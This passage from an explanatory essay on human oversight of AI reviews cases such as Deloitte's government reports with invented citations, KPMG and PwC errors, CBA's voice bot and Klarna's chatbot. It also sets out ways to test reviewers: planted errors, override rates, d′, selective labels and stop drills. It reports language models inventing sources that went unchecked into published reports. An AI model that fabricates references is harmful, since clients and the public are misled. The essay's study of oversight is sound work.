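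Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI assistant, for what the firm called publishing tasks: shortening a summary of the court case, and completing citations in the right style from a source list and draft citations that staff pasted in. A language model asked to complete a citation may invent whatever is missing.

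### Who checked the report

Several people did check the report, before and after its release:

| When | Who checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Deloitte's team | Some AI errors, which it corrected |
| 1 July 2025 | The department | Nine items about broken links and three about page numbers |
| August | Rudge and the journalist | The invented books, article and quotation |
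| After 22 August | Department staff, reference by reference | More than 40 entries in the final report that needed another look, many for small faults such as a wrong year |
| September | A Deloitte team under its chief risk officer | Further errors, corrected in a version of 26 September |
| After 3 October, when the department published that version | The Australian Financial Review | New citation errors |

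The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released emails that include the July list and the staff's later check. In that check, staff marked one reference as accurate even though its web address ended in repeated fragments of the department's own domain name, joined by plus signs. The fragments were probably left over from a chatbot's source links.

Deloitte's two accounts of its review are hard to reconcile. In September it wrote that the team had been trained to check AI output against source materials and had reviewed the output in line with that training. In an October apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if somebody read the citations without opening the sources. The published letters do not include the reviewer's name or the time spent on the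 review.

It is therefore only partly clear which conditions for meaningful oversight failed. The team could change any footnote and had its own source list to check against, so it probably had enough authority and information. Looking up a book in a library catalogue takes little competence. Time and incentive are the conditions most likely to have failed, but there is little evidence for either. The department's timetable left Deloitte one day, 3 July, to deal with final comments and formatting before delivery.

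The client's lack of information is better documented. In a letter of 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that Deloitte had never told it that generative AI had caused the errors, and said Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. An official who knew a language model had completed the citations would have had reason to check more than the links.

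### Correcting the corrections

Deloitte insisted that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true, since much of the work was code analysis and interviews. But Deloitte replaced six citations to various pages of one nonexistent book with citations to a single real book chapter. Since one source could replace the other so easily, the authors probably relied on neither.

Karp reports that two academics questioned whether the new version's citations of their work were relevant. According to HCAMag, staff had redone the citations by hand, so careless referencing is not only an AI problem. The department published a third version on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The September version disclosed the use of AI, but the change Deloitte described to the department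 covered only the agreed code analysis, which had not caused the false citations.

Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the total. By December 2025 the partner responsible was leaving, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The head of the employment department believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff but did not know how many. A partner normally controls staffing and deadlines, so it is fairer to hold the partner responsible than the employee who typed the prompt, though the public does not know who did what. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the Department of Finance was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers.

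### Two more government reports

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar failure. In May 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page health staffing plan that the firm had prepared for nearly C$1.6 million. That November, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan cited research papers that do not exist. Fortune (2025) adds that the plan also credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on.

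Deloitte used some of these citations to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness, which made them more serious than a wrong title in a footnote. CTV News describes one supposed article on the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of from overseas. A province could make spending decisions based on such a comparison.

Deloitte said AI had not written its Newfoundland health report but had supported a small number of citations, according to Particle.news' *Deloitte Accused of Fake Citations in $1.6 Million Newfoundland Health Report*. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* reports that the firm stood by its recommendations and called itself "fully responsible for the quality of our work". The province asked the firm to check its work. These accounts don't describe human review before publication, so we can't tell from them which condition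 failed.

In October 2026, Western Australia asked for a quick refund of the A$166,000 it had paid Deloitte for a study on merging three universities. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, describes false references, which critics first raised on Reddit, and wrong totals, which Guardian Australia found in an appendix. One total was given as A$399 million, although the two costs in it added up to A$659 million. Deloitte had called the false references minor errors, and the state said it had been told that none of the mistakes changed the findings. It is unclear whether AI caused the wrong totals, since people also make such mistakes in spreadsheets.

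Deloitte had disclosed in this report that it used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. This gave the client a warning that the federal department lacked, but the false references still got through, because disclosure helps only if someone then checks the sources.

The dates don't support the conclusion that Deloitte learned nothing from its first scandal. The Canadian report came out before the federal Australian one, and the Western Australian study also dates from 2025, so Deloitte may have finished it before changing its procedures.

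Other large accounting and consulting firms had similar trouble in 2026. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, attributed the errors to AI. PwC published reports in the Middle East that contained invented sources and a web address ending in "chatgpt.com". Clicking that link would have revealed the problem at once, so probably nobody checked the footnotes one by one. According to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026), PwC was the last of the four largest accounting firms to be caught publishing such material.

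### Commonwealth Bank and the voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed planned job cuts, though its AI may have worked as intended. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank told its union in July 2025 that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that sorts incoming customer calls.

The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. But the Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

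On 21 August the bank reversed the job cuts. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reports that the bank said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased, and that its chief executive said it had apologised. The employees could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave voluntarily. The bank also began a full review of its internal processes, according to The Market Online.

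Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. If an average call takes ten minutes, that reduction saves about 333 hours a week, the work of about nine full-time employees. Each call would have to take about 50 minutes of staff time to free up 45 people. The bank may have expected further savings, but it would have needed to explain their source.

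This was a failure of human command, because managers lacked accurate information about the workload when they decided how much of it the AI could take over. The people answering the phones had that information. Züger and colleagues found a similar gap between front-line staff and decision-makers at German lenders. A bank could avoid this mistake by tracking total calls, waiting times and overtime for a few months before cutting any jobs.

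The case does not show whether anyone could correct the bot's mistakes. Keeping 45 people on the phones helps callers who need a person, but it gives the bank no more control over the bot unless those employees can report its errors and get them fixed.

### Klarna hires people again

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known example of a firm that replaced service staff with AI and then changed course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that Klarna claimed the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and satisfied customers as well as human agents did. Finextra reports that Klarna had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 employees in a year by not replacing people who left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski,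 hoped to reach 2,000.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was hiring people again (Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers to know that "there will always be a human if you want" (MarketBeat, *Klarna Is Hiring Customer Service Agents After AI Couldn't Cut It*).

Klarna's chatbot still handled two thirds of inquiries, even though headlines suggested a retreat from AI. Klarna also reported 82% better response times and 25% fewer repeat issues since the launch, according to Customer Experience Dive. Those figures don't rule out poor service, because customers who give up on a chatbot don't come back with the same question, which also reduces repeat contacts.

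Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said its AI was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700. It also describes plans to recruit Klarna customers as agents, who would log in when demand was high. Klarna hoped these new staff would replace thousands of outsourced workers. Customers may well get better help this way, but on-demand shifts are a poor substitute for the permanent jobs Klarna stopped filling.

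The public record does not show whether any condition of oversight failed at Klarna, or which one. It does not mention anyone reviewing the chatbot's answers, and "lower quality" could mean wrong answers, cold answers or no way to reach a person. The lender in Zhejiang also brought people back, but its new loan officers decided cases and could overrule the AI. Klarna's new employees listen to customers who ask for a person, but most of the chatbot's conversations still go unreviewed.

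### What news reports leave out

These cases can show how oversight fails, but not how often. Suppose journalists know of ten consulting reports with invented sources. If firms wrote 1,000 reports with AI in that period, the known failure rate is 1%; if they wrote 100,000, it is 0.01%. Nobody outside the firms knows how many reports they wrote with AI, and nobody knows how many failures remain undiscovered.

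Successful reviews are even harder to count, because an analyst who deletes an invented source has no reason to publicize it. Deloitte's team caught some of the AI's errors before it delivered the federal report, but the public knows this only because the team missed others. Of the people in these cases, Rudge comes closest to a reviewer who caught a serious AI error. He worked for neither Deloitte nor its client, knew the subject well, and had no deadline to meet or client to please.

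News coverage probably overrepresents invented footnotes in government reports and almost entirely misses borrowers who were wrongly refused loans. Outsiders can spot a citation to an invented book far more easily than a bad recommendation, and governments publish many of the reports they buy. Companies usually keep their consultants' advice private, and banks do not publish their loan refusals.

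Databases and official registers are also incomplete. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes the federal Deloitte case, but its entry draws on press articles such as the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025), so an error that no journalist hears about is unlikely to appear there. Australia's finance minister reports to the Senate twice a year on whether consultants have broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers. The first three reports listed no breaches, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). But they cover only contracts of at least A$2 million, so Deloitte's A$440,000 review would not have appeared in them whatever the department's inquiry concluded.

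## How a firm can test whether its oversight works

A firm can learn much more by testing its own reviewers than by waiting for complaints or press reports, which reveal only the errors outsiders happen to notice. One measure is the override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers change. It is the easiest figure to collect, because most systems already log both the recommendation and the final decision, but it is nearly useless on its own.

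### Why the override rate is not enough

Spanish police use the VioGén system to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases (EDPS, 2025). Nobody can tell from this figure alone whether the officers had good reason to trust the system or had stopped judging cases for themselves.

A loan desk has the same problem. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 30 of the 1,000. One reads the files carefully, while the other picks files at random so that her override rate looks acceptable.

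| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right ones changed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 3% | 28 | 2 | 24 |
| Picks at random | 3% | 1 or 2 | 28 or 29 | about 77 |

With the symbols used earlier for the AI's error rate (*e*), the catch rate (*c*) and the false override rate (*f*), the override rate is

*c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

The bank knows the total but not *c* or *f*, and often not *e*, so many combinations of the three could produce the same total. A rate of 1% might mean that the AI makes few mistakes and the reviewer finds them all, or that she approves nearly everything without reading it.

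The override rate is more useful if the bank has measured the AI's error rate separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, recommends comparing the two. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override only 2%, they can't be catching more than a fifth of its errors. But a high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching most errors, because they may be overriding correct outputs.

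The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, treats the number of times reviewers override the AI as a starting point for investigation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers to explain their decisions whether or not they agree with the AI, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. A bank could have a second reviewer decide 50 of those cases from scratch. That would uncover some errors, but the second reviewer can be wrong too.

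### Planting known errors

Airports test their screeners more directly. Their X-ray software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airports also use the results to monitor individual screeners, who must attend remedial training if their monthly score falls below a set standard.

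A bank can do the same with wrong recommendations. The ICO's *Human review* suggests something similar, under the name "mystery shopping". On a loan desk, the test could work like this:

1. A small team outside the desk prepares invented applications for which it knows the right decision. In some of them it gives the reviewer a wrong recommendation, such as a refusal based on a severance payment that the system recorded as no income.
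2. It prepares other invented applications with right recommendations, so that it can also measure false overrides.
3. It mixes both kinds into the ordinary queue at unpredictable times.
4. The software intercepts each test file after the reviewer decides, so no money moves and no letter goes out.
5. The reviewer learns soon afterwards that the file was a test and whether she was right.

The team should choose errors with a clear right answer, such as mistakes in the data or in applying the bank's own rules. A loan that later defaulted is a poor example of a wrong approval, because some good risks default through bad luck. The reviewer must also be able to find evidence of the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether clues are accessible from whether the overseer notices them. If the only proof of the severance payment is in a system the reviewer can't open, her failure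 to find it shows a fault in the information she gets.

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 200 planted errors. Their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 47%. If they catch 8 of 20, the estimate is still 40%, but the interval runs from roughly 20% to 60%. A bank that wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% needs nearly 400 planted errors before the change and as many after it. Most desks can therefore measure the team's catch rate reasonably well within a few months, but not each reviewer's.

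Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the AI's own. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that the airport images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the test less effective. Errors planted in a language model's output may also be unrealistic, because the model's real mistakes may come with a fluent justification that a hand-made error lacks.

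Ghanem proposes a ratio that would show whether a test overstates how well a reviewer catches the AI's own errors. It divides her miss rate on those errors by her miss rate on errors from another source, such as ones planted for the test. If she misses 60% of planted errors but 84% of the real ones that the bank later discovers, the ratio is 1.4, so the planted test makes her look better than she is. A bank can collect real errors from appeals and audits and use them in later tests, but the hardest errors to spot may still be missing because nobody has found them.

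### Telling skill from suspicion

A reviewer can catch more of the AI's wrong recommendations just by overriding more often. A firm can use signal detection theory, from psychology, to measure separately how well she tells right recommendations from wrong ones and how readily she overrides.

The theory assumes that each file arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. The amounts form one bell curve for right recommendations and another, further along the scale, for wrong ones. She overrides whenever her suspicion passes a certain threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d-prime (*d′*). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formula to people who check AI-assisted work:

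*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(40%) is −0.253, *z*(3%) is −1.881 and *z*(1%) is −2.326. A reviewer with a 40% catch rate and a 3% false override rate has a *d′* of −0.253 + 1.881, or about 1.63. With the same catch rate and a 1% false override rate, her *d′* is about 2.07. A reviewer who overrides at random has equal catch and false override rates, so her *d′* is zero however often she overrides.

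The next table shows how the results of a reviewer with a *d′* of 1.63 change if she moves only her threshold. The AI makes 10,000 recommendations, and 5% of them are wrong.

| Her threshold | False override rate | Catch rate | Errors fixed | Errors created | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 64% | 318 | 950 | +632 |
| Medium | 3% | 40% | 200 | 285 | +85 |
| High | 1% | 24% | 121 | 95 | −26 |

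A manager who urged the reviewer to challenge the AI more could raise her catch rate from 40% to 64% but make the bank's decisions much worse. In this example, the decisions are best when her catch rate is lowest. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds that a general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that neither accuracy nor agreement with the AI reveals whether a new screen design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide. A bank that redesigns its loan screen should therefore report both rates along with *d′*. It still needs the break-even condition to decide whether the review is worthwhile, because *d′* doesn't account for how often the AI is wrong or what each error costs.

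Small tests also make *d′* unreliable. With 200 correct recommendations, making six false overrides instead of two lowers *d′* from 2.07 to 1.63, and that difference could easily be chance. If a reviewer catches none of her planted errors, the formula gives minus infinity. The usual correction adds one half to the number caught and one to the number planted, so 0 out of 10 counts as 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%.

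### Applicants who never got a loan

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes the bank thought of. To judge reviewers' real decisions, the bank needs to know how the loans turned out, but it never learns this for applicants it refused. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

Missing outcomes can affect most of a lender's data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, a US online lender. Of the applications it received in 2012, LendingClub issued loans for 53,367 and rejected 337,277. Of those loans, 8,644 defaulted, but how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted is unknown. None of the 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660 led to a loan, so the records contain no borrowers in that range to compare them with.

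For a bank that wants to evaluate its reviewers, the gap looks like this:

| AI recommends | Reviewer decides | Does the bank learn whether the applicant repays? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Refuse | No |
| Refuse | Approve | Yes |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |

A bank can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it never sees the mistakes a reviewer makes by overturning the AI's approvals. It does see the defaults when a reviewer approves applicants the AI had refused. Judging reviewers by their default rates therefore rewards excessive caution. The missing outcomes also distort tests of the AI itself. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses data on consumer loans and concludes that lenders must account for these missing outcomes both when they build a model and when they evaluate it.

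The most direct remedy is to lend to some applicants the bank would otherwise refuse. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a lending platform that normally approved about 44% of applications but approved all of them for three weeks. This gave the researchers repayment data for everyone who applied in that period.

Few banks would want to copy that, and they shouldn't, because a borrower who can't repay may end up with debt collectors and a damaged credit record. EU consumer credit law also restricts lending when the borrower is unlikely to repay. Approving a random sample of small, borderline loans is easier to defend. Suppose a bank approves 200 such loans of €1,000 each. If 50 default at a loss of €700 each and the other 150 bring in €80 each in interest, the experiment costs €23,000. The bank learns that about 25% of these applicants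 default, with an interval from 19% to 31%, but it learns nothing about applicants far below the cut-off.

The best cases to include are applications that the AI recommended approving and the reviewer refused. Lending to a random fifth of these applicants, whom the AI has already rated acceptable, tests the reviewer's overrides directly. The bank should leave out anyone refused for suspected fraud or because they plainly can't afford the loan. It never needs to refuse good applicants at random, since a refusal produces no information about repayment.

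Some banks can learn part of the answer without making any extra loans. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences in how strict decision-makers are. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two officers. The strict one approves 700, of which 56 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of which 80 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 100 loans account for the 24 extra defaults, so about a quarter of the applicants whom only the strict officer refuses would default. That assumption may be wrong, because the officers may also disagree about which applicants are riskier.

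### Comparing reviewed and unreviewed decisions

A bank can measure the whole effect of human review by sending a random half of its applications to reviewers and letting the AI decide the rest. Unlike a planted test, this comparison includes the AI's real errors, the reviewers' soft information and the cost of their time. The car lender also assigned applications at random, but nobody there reviewed the machine's decisions.

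The bank should compare profit per application, including applications it refused. A refused application produces neither income nor loan losses, so the bank knows the profit for every application. Default rates alone would favour whichever group refused more people. Profit per application still leaves out the harm to wrongly refused applicants, so the bank would also need the random approvals described above.

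The main practical difficulty is the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 5% to 4.5%, the bank needs about 28,000 loans in each group, and it must then wait a year or two for defaults to occur. The experiment also halves the number of files reviewers handle. Unless the bank cuts their reviewing hours to match, they will have more time per file than usual, and the results will overstate how well review normally works.

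In the EU, a bank can run this test only on loans that it may lawfully decide automatically, and applicants in the unreviewed group keep their right to ask for human intervention. The ethical case for the test is fairly good while the bank doesn't know whether its reviewers help. Once the results are clear, the bank should end the test and give everyone the better process.

### Who gets reviewed, and how fast

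A reviewer can't correct an error that never reaches her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs a system sends for review. If a bank's system sends 60% of its wrong recommendations to a reviewer and she catches 40% of those, the bank corrects only 24% of the system's errors. To measure this overall rate, the bank should plant some errors before the system selects files for review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends a similar end-to-end measure for companies that develop the most advanced AI, and notes that nobody has published such a test of their human reviewers.

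Averages can also hide differences in how customers are treated, as in the ICO's recruitment example, where only high-scoring candidates got a proper review. A bank should calculate catch rates and review times separately for recommended approvals and refusals, and for groups such as women and men. With planted files, it can compare groups directly by using two versions of the same application that differ only in the applicant's first name. If reviewers overturn 50 of 100 wrongful refusals when the applicant has a man's name but only 30 of 100 when the applicant has a woman's name, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

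Review time is easy to record but also easy to misread. An expert may need only a minute for a simple file, and a long review may include an unrelated phone call. The bank can first ask several reviewers to work through typical files carefully and note how long they take. If a careful review takes 12 minutes and the usual one takes two, the reviewers are probably skipping something. Comparing catch rates on quiet and busy days would help confirm this.

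The Dutch Data Protection Authority also wants organisations to track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. A successful appeal identifies an error that both the AI and the reviewer missed. A low number of appeals may mean that the decisions are good or that the appeal form is hard to find. A bank could review a random sample of refusals as if the applicants had appealed, and compare the share it overturns with the share of actual appeals that succeed.

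### Stopping the system and working without it

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A bank can test its control with a drill. In a copy of the loan system, the test team sets the income feed to return zero for every applicant and records how long the desk overseeing the system takes to notice, stop the system, find the affected applicants and correct their decisions. If the system decides five applications a minute and the desk stops it 35 minutes after the fault begins, 175 applicants will have received decisions based on false data. The desk should then decide some applications by hand to test whether it can keep working without the system.

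Reviewers' ability to judge cases without the AI can fade unnoticed while the AI is running well. The EDPS checklist suggests regular tests without the system. A bank could give each reviewer 50 old loan applications twice a year, with the AI's recommendation removed, and compare her answers with what a panel decided or how the loans turned out. It should use different applications each time so that nobody can remember the answers.

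The bank should run the first of these tests before it introduces the AI. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) cites a 1989 finding from American Express in Britain, where loan officers were right less than half the time about whether borderline applicants would default. A simple decision tree was right in 70% of these cases. If a bank first tested such officers after they had worked with an AI for two years, it might blame the AI for a weakness they already had.

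Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the AI's. This adds time, but the bank can then count how often a reviewer gives up a right answer for a wrong recommendation, which is a fairly direct measure of automation bias. If a reviewer often does this but does well without the AI, the bank knows she has the skill and isn't using it.

### Testing the review of consulting reports

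A consulting firm can test its oversight by planting errors in the parts of a report that have a right answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for science that would transfer quite easily. The firm takes a report it has already verified, changes one thing, such as a growth rate, and gives it to partners who haven't seen it. It asks some simply to approve the report and others to look for errors. If the second group finds the error far more often, the partners know how to check but don't normally do it. If both groups miss it, they may need better training or access to the data.

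For live reports, somebody should open every source and confirm that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it. Checking only a sample can miss false references. In a report with 140 references, seven of them false, a random sample of 20 has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of the false ones. Checking all 140 at three minutes each takes seven hours, which costs very little compared with the fee for a large report. If the firm does this check after the partner has approved the draft, it can record how many false references the partner missed.

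The main recommendation needs independent re-analysis. A second analyst receives the client's question, the data and the interview notes, but not the draft, and recalculates the important figures from the original inputs. Because this is expensive, a firm might do it for one project in 20, chosen at random, and for any recommendation that could cost the client a great deal. This measures how often the two analyses disagree, not how often oversight catches errors, because the second analyst may be wrong. A senior colleague who doesn't know which version is the original can then compare the arguments and evidence.

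### What testing changes and what it misses

Reviewers who know about planted errors may check more carefully than they otherwise would, so the measured catch rate may overstate how many errors they would catch once testing stops. They may also become too suspicious and override more correct recommendations for real customers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports that people who oversaw an AI grading system often rechecked every student's test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Fear of missing a planted error could lead loan reviewers to do the same.

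*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) more broadly criticizes research on oversight for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Planting errors in a real queue is less artificial than a laboratory experiment, but it still tests whether someone can find an error that a colleague invented. The best response is to keep planting errors indefinitely at a low rate and to compare the results with real errors found later. If testing makes reviewers more alert, continuing it at least preserves that benefit.

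Monitoring can also discourage overrides. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the Polish employment advisers rarely went against their algorithm partly because they knew the system recorded every change. A bank should tell its staff that it plants errors, but not when, and use the results first for training and workload decisions. Results from only 20 or 30 test files also give it little statistical basis for punishing an individual.

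A firm, especially a small lender, may reasonably object to the cost of testing. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, with empirical tests, which need expertise and have to be repeated. They suggest using a test where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. A lender could begin with the checklist and a few dozen planted errors, and test again when it changes the model or the loan screen. Langer, Lazar and Baum also point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once, so a lender must choose one before it can count unfair decisions as errors.

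Accuracy doesn't measure dignity or accountability, so the bank has to check those separately. To check dignity, it can ask refused applicants whether they had a chance to explain their situation and understood why they were refused, though an applicant's satisfaction is not a reliable measure of fair treatment. To check accountability, it could pick 20 decisions at random and ask whoever signed each one to explain it without reading out the AI's text. It would also need to check that the signer could have decided differently.

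### A test plan for one lending desk

Take a desk of six reviewers who handle 3,000 small consumer loans a month with an AI's recommendation, at about 15 minutes each. A six-month test could combine the methods above:

1. Before the test begins, the bank defines what counts as an error, measures the AI alone on invented files with known answers, and has each reviewer decide 50 old files without the AI.
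2. Over six months, the test team plants 200 wrong recommendations and 400 right ones. Half of the files carry a woman's name and half a man's.
3. The bank drops the desk's daily target in half of the weeks, which it chooses at random.
4. It runs one unannounced stop drill on a copy of the system.
5. At the end, each reviewer decides another 50 old files without the AI.

The planted files and the unaided tests take about 300 hours, or 7% of the desk's normal working time, not counting the time to prepare the files. Each of the five conditions of meaningful oversight has its own test. The limits in the last column are examples, and the bank should set its own before it sees any results.

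| Condition | Test | Result that calls for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Follow 40 real overrides through to the customer's letter; run the stop drill | A manager reversed an override without giving a reason, or the desk took more than 15 minutes to stop the system |
| Information | For each missed error, check whether the evidence was on the reviewer's screen | The evidence was missing in more than a tenth of cases |
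| Competence | Compare decisions without the AI at the start and the end | The desk's average score is low at the start, or falls by more than 7 percentage points |
| Time | Compare normal review times with the time a careful review takes | The usual review takes less than half as long, or reviewers catch far fewer errors on busy days |
| Incentive | Compare catch rates in weeks with and without the daily target; ask staff anonymously what happens after an override | Reviewers catch clearly more without the target, or say that overrides harm their appraisals |

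With about 100 planted errors in each kind of week, the test of the daily target will reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. A smaller difference would be a reason to continue the test.

A firm should test reviewers' authority first, because a bank gains nothing from training reviewers to find more errors if managers quietly reverse their overrides. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the practical capacity to judge independently, and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

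The bank can then compare the results to decide what to fix. Reviewers who do well without the AI but miss planted errors probably need more time, a different target or a screen that asks for their own decision first. Reviewers who do badly in both tests need training or better information, and a longer review alone may not help them. If reviewers still create more errors than they fix after these changes, the bank should move them from routine files to cases where they have information the AI lacks.
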